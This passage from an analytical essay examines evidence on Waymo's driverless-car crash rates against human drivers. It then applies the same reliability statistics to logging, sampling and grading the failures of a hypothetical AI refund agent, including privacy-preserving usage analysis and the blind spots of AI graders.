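Three crashes is a small number to support so strong a claim, so the estimate needs an interval. In the March data Waymo also had three serious-injury crashes, against about 50 expected. If its true average over that distance were 8.8 crashes, it would have had three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if the average were 0.6, it would have had three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval is thus 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and dividing by 50 gives a reduction of between 82% and 99%. With the June data the interval is 85% to 99%. These intervals treat the human rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate. Even at the unfavourable end of the June interval, that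 estimate would have to be more than six times too high for the difference to disappear.

The same test applies to the doubt about San Francisco, the area that accounts for about 33 of the 58 expected crashes. If Waymo's estimate of the human serious-injury crash rate there were 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 34, and the three actual crashes would still be 91% below it.

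Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but this result is weaker evidence in cities where it has driven less. In Los Angeles, average human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, and the chance that they would have had none is less than 1 in 10,000. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles, they would have had about two, and the chance of none is roughly 15%.

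Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The software can keep its own car from running a red light, but it has less control over whether another driver hits the car from behind.

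In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This estimate is the difference between the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers and the 183 that happened, assuming that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. It is sensitive to the correction for under-reporting, which alone accounts for about 330 of the 841.

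### Outside checks

Waymo collects the data, chooses the method and writes most of the papers. Quartz reports that critics have called for more independent evaluations for this reason. The company also decides which results to show first, and in June 2025 it rearranged the hub to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). The choice is defensible because severe crashes matter more and human drivers leave many minor ones unreported, but the reductions are also larger for severe crashes than for minor ones. Anyone can still download the data on milder outcomes.

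Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger wrote the main independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the federal reports on driverless cars and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They began with 1,692 reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property or during manual driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. That left 736, of which they judged only 22% serious enough to report to the police, including every case they marked "maybe".

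Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the 82% Waymo found using a different method. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where the researchers compared Waymo's cars on the city's dense streets with human drivers across the whole region. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may also have contributed.

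Some of Waymo's results by crash type don't appear in the IIHS study's smaller sample. In that sample, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, 19% more than the human rate would predict, while the hub reports 86% fewer cyclist injuries. With only three crashes, the interval runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many, so the two results don't really conflict, but the study doesn't confirm the claim about cyclists either.

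The study is only partly independent of Waymo. The company supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes, nearly all of which have passages blacked out. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. But they made their own assessment of the crashes and their own estimate of the human crash rate, which are the parts of the calculation that leave the most room for judgement.

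Insurance claims offer another check. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against its cars with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. In the first study, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, in case the advantage came from newer brakes and sensors. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% and 90%.

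These are liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible, so they come closer to measuring fault than the crash counts do. They also don't depend on anyone filing a police report. But Waymo employees helped write the studies, and claims can be filed long after a crash.

A company might also hide crashes. The Los Angeles Times quotes sceptics who point out that operators have an incentive to under-report or misclassify them. Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, didn't fully report a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It later accepted a consent order from NHTSA. But serious crashes are hard to hide for long, because they involve police officers, hospitals and other drivers. Waymo would have to have hidden about 55 of them for its true rate to match the human one.

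### Why deaths remain unsettled

At the national death rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times names three fatal crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a collision of at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) dates it to January 2025. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in a Dallas crash of several vehicles, including a Waymo. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes.

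The comparison excludes the Dallas crash, which came after the June data and outside the five cities covered. That leaves two deaths, compared with three expected at the RAND rate. Drivers as dangerous as the national average would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's death rate runs from 92% below the human rate to 2.4 times the human rate, so the record is consistent with cars that are much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

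The RAND rate is a poor match for Waymo's figures because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, while Waymo's figures count vehicles in crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On city streets, excluding freeways, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo had two. At the human rate, two or fewer would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The data suggest that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, but not with 95% confidence, since the 95% interval for Waymo's rate extends to about 20% above the human rate.

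Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a result on deaths and will publish one when it calculates that it could detect a real difference. Meanwhile it points to indirect evidence. Its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. In a simulation of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations make a lower death rate plausible, but they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only the software would cause.

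If the Dallas death counts too, Waymo needs to drive a total of roughly 710 million miles without a fourth death to show that its rate is no higher than RAND's. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so reaching that total would take about two more years at the present pace.

### What the comparison covers

All these results apply only to the surface streets of five American cities with little or no snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only where they can operate today. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with human drivers in the same places, who have the same mild weather. This answers the objection that the comparison is unfair, but it doesn't show that the result would hold in a Chicago winter, and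 Waymo doesn't claim that it would.

Waymo has begun driving on freeways but leaves them out of its comparison because it says it has too few miles there. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Nobody has yet published a comparable result for this substantial part of driving.

Even on the same streets, the comparison between Waymo and human drivers isn't exact. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the public data on human driving are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may therefore do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, which would make Waymo look worse, because crash rates are higher at night. Differences in speed may make Waymo look better, because nearly half of its crashes were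 on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for people, and slower crashes injure fewer people.

People also disagree about whether the average driver is the right standard. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting, and Streetsblog USA called it a "way too low" safety bar in a headline. Waymo says it wants to know how adding its cars to traffic changes the number of crashes, and the actual mix of drivers is the right comparison for that question. In simulations, Waymo uses a tougher standard, an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to ask how the cars compare with either the average driver or an attentive one, and add that a lower crash rate than people's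 doesn't by itself make a car safe.

The 271.3 million miles also cover many versions of the software, and strictly speaking a reliability claim should apply to one configuration. Waymo answers that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, that most of the miles are recent, and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it. Most of the miles are indeed recent, since its cars had driven only about 50 million of them by the end of 2024.

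The objection about sample size also weakens as the fleet grows. Between the March and June releases, Waymo's cars drove another 50.7 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about ten serious-injury crashes. Waymo's total of such crashes stayed at three. Unless late police reports change that, three months of driving are now enough to show a difference. A quarter's data probably still covers several software releases, but it describes the cars now on the road much better than an average since 2020 does.

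In confusing situations, the software in a Waymo car can also request information from a remote worker at the company. Critics ask whether such a car is really autonomous, and Waymo replies that an outside audit found its practice in line with industry standards. For measuring reliability, whether the car counts as autonomous matters less than how the cars and workers operate together. The crash rate reflects both, so it might no longer apply if Waymo halved the number of workers or gave them other duties. Outsiders can't easily study the workers' contribution because the federal database doesn't distinguish between advising a car and steering it remotely.

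### Harms outside the count

A driverless car has one fewer person to injure and is often empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS study, 81% of crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with an occupied one. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction.

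Empty miles matter more when crashes are counted per mile with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger. The human rate of 3.77 needs little adjustment because a private car's driver is usually the one making the trip. Waymo's reduction would then be about 64%, which is still large. Robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo says total driving would have to increase by more than 80% before crashes went up, but this appears to understate the increase needed. At an 82% lower crash rate, more than five Waymo miles would have to replace each mile that a person would have driven.

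Some harms never enter the count. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the federal order may require a report, but the comparison leaves the crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. There is a good reason for this, since police records omit the human drivers who cause crashes in the same way, but it means that nobody knows whether driverless cars do so more often. (If another car hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road, the crash does count.)

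City officials also worry about cars that get in the way of firefighters or drive into construction sites. Blocking a fire engine may lead to a death without a collision. An injury crash rate also gives all injuries the same weight. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. On the hub, a crash like that adds one to the same total as a rear-end collision that causes a sore neck.

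Waymo's cars are still very probably in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets, and the conclusion about serious injuries could hold even if the estimates contained quite large errors. To find out whether the cars delay its ambulances, a city would need to define failure differently and count those failures separately.

### Operators that publish less

Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because only Waymo volunteers the necessary figures. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but don't have to report miles, or whether a human driver was in the car. Amazon's Zoox had 18 crashes in California in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times, but calculating a comparable rate would require knowing how far its driverless cars went and where.

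Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports, comparing each type's share of driverless crashes with its share of human crashes. This can reveal that a fleet has an unusually large share of, say, collisions while turning. It can't show whether the fleet crashes often, because an operator whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

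Crash counts alone can't show whether Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, because the federal data don't show how far each company's cars drove. Teoh and colleagues counted the driverless crashes they thought people would report to the police, and found 41 for Cruise and 64 for Waymo. Cruise stopped driving without humans in October 2023, and 38 of its 41 crashes happened that year, when Waymo had 16. But Cruise's cars may also have driven much farther than Waymo's that year. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with separate totals for cars with and without a driver. They also warn that reading crash reports one by one won't be practical for much longer as the fleets grow.

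## What must be recorded about each use

Unlike outsiders studying Zoox, the retailer with the refund agent already has a log of every use. But engineers usually design such logs for fixing software, so the logs may contain little more than times and error codes. To calculate failure rates, the retailer also has to record the configuration, type of request and outcome for every request, including those that went well.

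### Choosing the unit

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, measure exposure in execution time, the time a processor spends running a program, because software can fail only when it runs. A failure rate measured this way depends on the speed of the processor. For large systems, they suggest counting commands or transactions instead and multiplying by the average time each one takes. The owner of an AI agent has more units to choose from, including messages, conversations, tasks, tool calls (each use of outside software, such as the order database) and hours.

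The choice of unit can reverse a result. Suppose the retailer compares two versions of its agent over 10 million requests each. The old version makes 100 wrong payments and the new one makes 150. The new version also looks things up more often, writes fewer but longer messages and runs on faster hardware.

| Unit | Old version | New version | Wrong payments per 100,000 units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
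| Requests decided | 10 million | 10 million | 1.0, then 1.5 | up 50% |
| Conversations | 8 million | 8 million | 1.25, then 1.88 | up 50% |
| Messages from the agent | 40 million | 20 million | 0.25, then 0.75 | up 200% |
| Tool calls | 50 million | 100 million | 0.20, then 0.15 | down 25% |
| Hours of running time | 200,000 | 150,000 | 50, then 100 | up 100% |

The new version looks better per tool call only because it makes twice as many calls. The agent makes one payment decision per request, so wrong payments should be measured per request. In general, the unit should be whatever gives the system one chance to fail. The retailer should count tool calls if the failure is opening the wrong customer's file, because that can happen at any lookup.

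Hours are a suitable unit of use for an agent that works for long stretches without separate requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At one failure per 1,000 hours, an average user would have about one failure a year. The same report covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. If 400 of those sessions had failed, the failure rate would be one in 1,000 sessions, but as many as one person in 590 could have experienced a failure.

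Even "request" needs a definition. A fraudster might try twenty wordings on the same order and get paid on the last one. The agent's failure rate is then 1 in 20 if the retailer counts requests, but 1 in 1 if it counts orders. More unsuccessful attempts would lower the failure rate per request, even though the retailer lost just as much money. The retailer can store the order number with each request and count both ways. Storing several units takes almost no extra space, and a unit that wasn't recorded usually can't be reconstructed later.

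### One complete record

Pan and colleagues say an agent's log should link each task, with its configuration and exposure, to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, its permissions, any human intervention, the effects outside the system and the severity of any failure. The log for one request, in which a customer says that a $40 parcel never arrived, could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
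|---|---|---|
| Request and order | Request 48213, order 9917, first attempt | Is this a new case or another try at an old one? |
| Time | 28 December, 14:02 | Which period does it belong to? |
| Exposure | 1 request, 4 messages, 5 tool calls, 72 seconds | How much does it add to each denominator? |
| Configuration | Model version 6.2, instructions version 31, refund policy of 1 December, fraud filter version 8 | Which system made the decision? |
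| Operating conditions | Domestic customer, English, lost-parcel claim, $40 order | Does the reliability claim cover this request, and which group is it in? |
| Information retrieved | Order details; courier status "in transit", last updated 26 December | What did the agent have to go on? |
| Actions | Looked up the order, tracking and policy, ran the fraud filter, paid $40 | What did the agent do? |
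| Permission | Payments up to $100 without approval | Did it have the authority to do that? |
| Human intervention | None before payment | Did a person change the result? |
| Outcome | 9 January: courier's photo shows delivery on 27 December, so the customer wasn't entitled | Was it a failure? |
| Grader | Refunds auditor, failure definition version 3 | Who decided, and by what rule? |
| Severity | $40, not recovered | How bad was it, and did anyone put it right? |
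| Selection for checking | Random, 1 in 5 lost-parcel claims | How many requests does this checked case stand for? |

An engineer can see from this record that the courier's data was two days old, so the fix may be a fresher data feed rather than a better model. The chat alone would not reveal the old data, because it shows only a polite customer and a reasonable decision.

The outcome is known twelve days after the payment. Until then, the correct entry is "unknown", as it is for Waymo's crashes while police reports are pending. If the retailer's software counts a blank as a success, the latest weeks will always look better than they were.

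The entry for human intervention lets the retailer measure the agent's reliability separately from that of the whole refund service. If the agent proposes five wrong payments per 100,000 requests and clerks stop four of them, the service makes only one. A retailer that recorded only completed payments might conclude that it didn't need the clerks. If it then removed them, its losses would be five times as high.

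An agent can also pass a request to a person without proposing anything. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour when the agent lacks the basis for a decision. That seems right, but an agent that passed every request to a person would have a failure rate of zero. Reports should therefore give the failure rate together with the share of requests that the agent decided itself.

With chat assistants, the user is usually the person who intervenes. Anthropic (2026) describes a Stanford study of conversations with its assistant Claude, in which people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of cases and usually adapted Claude's writing rather than using it word for word. An invented figure does users no harm if they notice and delete it, but it may if they paste it into a tax return, and the two conversations can look identical.

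Severity matters because a few failures can account for most of the damage. If an agent makes 99 wrong payments of $40 and one of $4,000, the large payment costs more than all the others combined. Musa and Ackerman recommend sorting failures into severity classes and dividing the overall failure rate among them, which requires recording the severity of every failure, however small. Hong and colleagues looked at 72 reliability failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news stories, and found deaths or injuries in 29 of them. This 40% share can't be applied to AI failures in general, because newspapers rarely report failures that hurt no one.

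### The operational profile

An operational profile lists what users ask for and how often. It can guide the choice of test cases, and Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, also uses it to divide development effort among a product's functions. A sample profile in slides by Musa (1999) lists answered voice calls (18% of use) and unanswered ones (17%) as separate operations, presumably because the software has to do different things next.

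If $p_i$ is the share of requests of type $i$ and $f_i$ is the failure rate for that type, the overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to image classifiers and similar components. It measures the probability that a random input is misclassified, with the operational profile determining how likely each input is. Two users of the same classifier can therefore correctly report different failure rates.

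A change in the mix of requests can raise the overall rate, as lost-parcel claims do after Christmas. It can also lower the rate while the agent gets worse at something. The refund agent's first two quarters of the year might look like this:

| | January to March | | April to June | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Wrong payments / requests | Per 100,000 | Wrong payments / requests | Per 100,000 |
| Lost parcels | 180 / 900,000 | 20 | 81 / 270,000 | 30 |
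| Everything else | 81 / 8,100,000 | 1.0 | 87 / 8,730,000 | 1.0 |
| All requests | 261 / 9,000,000 | 2.9 | 168 / 9,000,000 | 1.9 |

The overall rate fell by more than a third, but only because customers lost fewer parcels. The agent became 50% more likely to pay a false lost-parcel claim, and it did no better on anything else. Applying the spring failure rates to the retailer's winter mix of requests gives 3.9 per 100,000, so next winter will probably be worse than the last one unless somebody fixes the agent. Waymo's researchers make the same kind of adjustment when they weight human crash rates by where Waymo's cars drive.

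The retailer can do this calculation only if it recorded the type of every request. If it sorts only the failures by type, it will find that lost parcels caused 180 wrong payments in the first quarter and 81 in the second, and may wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

### When the groups get small

After finding one bad group, the retailer may want to look for others. Dividing requests by twenty types of claim, ten price bands and five languages makes 1,000 groups, which average 3,000 requests each in a month with 3 million requests. If none of the 3 million failed, the retailer could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the overall failure rate is below 1 in a million. For a group of 3,000 requests with no failures, the same rule shows only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

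A month with failures doesn't give the retailer a reliable failure rate for each group either. At an overall rate of 1 per 100,000, there will be 30 wrong payments, and if they are independent, they will fall in about 30 different groups. Each of those groups will appear to fail once in 3,000 requests, over 30 times the average, and the other 970 will appear never to fail.

Partial pooling is a compromise between treating every group separately and treating them all as one. Each group's estimate combines its own record with the average of similar groups. For a group with $x$ failures in $n$ requests, and an average rate $F$ among similar groups, a simple version is

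$$\text{estimate} = \frac{x + wF}{n + w}$$

The average counts as much as evidence from $w$ requests. $w$ should be large if the groups seem to have similar underlying rates and small if they differ a lot. The retailer can estimate it from how much the groups vary beyond what chance would produce.

If the average is 1 failure per 100,000 requests and $w$ is 50,000, a group with no failures in 3,000 requests gets an estimate of 0.9 per 100,000. A group with one failure in 3,000 requests gets 2.8, although its raw rate is 33. If that second group keeps failing at the same rate, its estimate rises to 13 after ten failures in 30,000 requests and to 29 after 100 in 300,000, because its own record counts for more as requests accumulate.

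The method assumes that the groups are comparable, so the retailer should leave out lost parcels, which it already knows are different. Pooling also makes a small, dangerous group look fairly ordinary at first. I would use these estimates to decide which groups to investigate, but I would be much more careful about using them in a reliability claim for one group, because most of the evidence would come from the others.

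### What can be deleted

The retailer doesn't need to keep every conversation forever. For a settled request that went well, it can delete the text and add one to a running total for that day, configuration and type of request. It can still calculate every rate in this section from these totals, as long as it chose the types beforehand.

Musa and Ackerman proposed building a usage meter into software that runs on customers' own machines. The meter would count transactions, and customers would report the reading at intervals and whenever something failed. This measures exposure without recording what anyone typed.

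The retailer must keep some details longer. To count incidents rather than payments, it must be able to tell that eight wrong payments used the same wording or went to the same person. It can replace names with random codes, but if it deletes the codes, it can no longer detect clusters. Pan and colleagues accept that a company may protect sensitive content if enough of the trail remains to reconstruct a failure.

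Totals also can't be recounted under a new definition of failure. If the retailer later decides that turning away an honest customer is a failure too, it can't find those cases in a table of counts. Keeping the full text of a small random sample for longer would let it apply the new definition to old requests. It should also keep the text of any request whose outcome is still unknown.

The retailer needs a complete count of exposure, but it can check outcomes on a sample if it knows each request's chance of selection. Suppose that in the spring quarter it checks 1 in 5 lost-parcel claims and 1 in 50 other requests, and finds 16 wrong payments among the claims and 2 among the other requests. Each of the 16 represents five wrong payments and each of the 2 represents 50, so the estimate is 180, fairly close to the true 168. Dividing the 18 failures by the 228,600 requests checked, without these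 weights, would give a rate nearly four times too high. Sampling also reduces precision. The estimate of 100 wrong payments on other requests comes from only two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 360.

### Studying use without reading conversations

People tell chat assistants about their illnesses and their employers' plans, so a company that runs one can't simply have its staff read a sample of the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without people reading the raw conversations.

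Clio takes a sample of conversations, and a model answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then converts the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and groups similar ones. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so Clio is cheap enough to run regularly.

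Human reviewers checked 200 of Clio's conversation summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. They also found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. In a test of the whole process, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into 20 known categories with 94% accuracy. Accuracy was 84% on artificial conversations about harmful subjects. Claude wrote the test conversations, and real ones may be messier. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

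Clio is accurate enough to give good estimates of the common parts of an operational profile. An error of a few percent hardly matters for a topic that makes up a tenth of all use, but it could be far larger than the entire share of a topic that makes up a thousandth. Clio also puts each conversation into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on its Claude.ai website cover several topics.

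Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures apply to the topics of conversations. The 2024 paper did not validate the system for judging Claude's behavior, which a failure count would require. The nearest test compared human and model rankings of how harmful 200 conversations were, and found a correlation of 0.84. The two mostly agreed on which conversations were more harmful, but the test did not establish how many were harmful enough to count as failures.

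The wording of a question can also produce reports of failures that didn't happen. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't offer "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Its descriptions then tend to be exaggerated, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends against using these groups to measure how common a harm is and suggests fixed categories instead. Mistakes in the questions are hard to catch because nobody can check the answers against the conversations. The three teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats in which people use AI more casually. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's real traffic.

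A transcript doesn't record what happened after the conversation ended, so better questions about it wouldn't help. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limits. If the retailer ran a system like Clio on its refund chats, it could learn that 3% of customers said their parcel was lost, but the chats wouldn't include the courier's photo that proves one of them wrong.

Clio also can't show rare failures, because it leaves out groups below a minimum size to protect privacy. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the system never analyses a particular customer's behaviour, so it can't produce a failure rate for one customer either. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes the minimum sizes, allows links back to individual accounts and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. A company could investigate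 failures the same way, but it would give up much of the privacy that makes the research version acceptable.

Even the research version offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and couldn't. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and found that layered protections of this kind can leak private information.

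Newer methods use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. *Urania* (2025) applies it to a system much like Clio, but summarizes keywords selected by a noisy count instead of writing free-form summaries of conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) uses Urania to study image requests, and points out that Urania's protection doesn't depend on a model removing every private detail. According to *SHIP* (2026), Urania also adds noise to the group sizes it releases.

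This noise does little harm to an operational profile. If the noise typically changes a count by ten, the retailer would still know that it had about 270,000 lost-parcel claims in the spring. But the retailer couldn't tell three wrong payments from none, so it would have to count wrong payments from its own unaltered records.

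## Finding and counting failures that nobody reports

Unlike a car crash, a wrong refund usually goes unnoticed, so the retailer can't tell which payments were failures even from a complete log of requests. Suppose the agent is much worse than the retailer hoped and pays wrongly on 0.1% of requests, or 100 times a day. To find those payments, the retailer can collect complaints, have people review a random sample, write automatic rules, have an AI model grade every request, or check later what happened to the parcel.

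### What each method misses

Complaints are easy to collect, but they come from people who noticed a failure and were harmed by it. If the retailer relied on complaints, it would hear only from the honest customers its agent had turned away, and it might respond by making the agent more generous.

Users of chat assistants often say nothing about a failure, even when it leaves them worse off. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from the WildChat collection, and the model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of those failures and gave some sign in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

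The 79% needs some discounting because most of the conversations contain only one user message, leaving the user no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, the figure falls to 50%. The labels are also uncertain. A second model gave the same failure label 94% of the time, but both models used the same summary of warning signs. When they read only the conversations, agreement fell to 86%, and two models can agree on a wrong label. The chats date from 2023 and 2024. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same questions, the failure rate dropped from 42% to under 10%, though most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The exact share is therefore doubtful, but a count of complaints from chat users could easily miss half of all failures, since many people who object in the chat never file a complaint.

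The share of failures that go unreported also varies by subject. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most closely associated with software development, where users are often experts and can see that the code doesn't run. A company that used complaints to rank its products by reliability might put its coding assistant last just because users notice more of its failures.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports that 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) were silent, meaning they set off no monitoring alert. This is much weaker evidence. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, and an outside engineer reviewed 20 of them but checked only the type of failure. Failures of the evaluation itself count as silent by definition, and without those five incidents the share is 14 of 31 (45%). The list also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates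 from 1999 and has nothing to do with language models. Somebody eventually discovered every incident on the list, so it can't show how many failures stay hidden.

Reviewing a random sample avoids the bias in complaints, because requests are selected whether or not anyone complained. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 requests for each wrong payment, which takes 33 hours at two minutes per request. Reviewers also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately read 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, but only 8 were marked by both. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had found a real defect that the other had missed. Even a reader who misses nothing else can't catch a false claim if the record doesn't contain the evidence that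 it is false.

Automatic rules take so little compute that they can run on every request. They can catch two refunds for one order, or a payment above the agent's limit, with almost no mistakes, but they catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of in advance.

Comparing a system's answers to the same question in different languages can reveal failures without anyone knowing the right answer. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, Meng (2026) put the same questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English to a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but in 5 of the 27 groups of questions, the best and worst languages differed by at least three points. This was a company researcher's pilot with 81 samples, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't prove its value. The comparison would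 also miss any answer that is wrong in all three languages.

AI graders can read every request and flag problems that no rule covers. But a grader, like a second model that approves payments, may accept the same false claims that mislead the agent. Graders that score one message at a time also miss problems that develop over a conversation. For example, OpenAI says that signs of a user's risk of self-harm can be subtle and spread across messages.

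Later outcomes are the best evidence, because a courier's photo doesn't depend on how convincing the customer was. But they arrive late, and for many requests they never do. For example, the retailer will rarely find out whether a customer it refused was honest. If 60% of lost-parcel claims have photos, the retailer can't assume that the other 40% are similar, since a thief would prefer a courier who takes no photos.

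### A check that flagged nothing

Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI model graded each conversation, and a separate automatic check determined whether it counted as a failure. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but an analyst who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as placing an order that the customer hadn't clearly confirmed.

Judging by the logs, the AI grader could detect these defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the order confirmation or the cart. The scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the grader put 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the form and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

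So the "one in five" in the title reflects one badly connected system more than it reflects AI grading. It is also unclear how accurate the grader's notes were. The grader suspected a bug in 57% of conversations, while the two people who read a sample of 80 found defects in 11% and 19% of them, respectively. Unless both readers missed most of the defects, many of the notes were false alarms.

The percentages probably won't apply to other systems. The conversations are software-generated, all concern one client, and include many difficult orders by design, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. But any company could make the same wiring mistake. The retailer can test for it by putting a few payments it knows are wrong through its monitoring and checking whether they appear in the final count.

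### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good decisions that it flags by mistake. Suppose the retailer's AI grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which sounds excellent. On a day with 100,000 requests, it produces these results:

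| | Wrong payments | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,400 | 99,410 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 0.59% of requests, almost six times the true failure rate, and about 15% of those flags are real failures. Good decisions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so the grader's small error rate on good decisions produces most of the flags. If the agent met the retailer's original target of 1 failure per 100,000 requests, about one flag in 560 would be a real failure.

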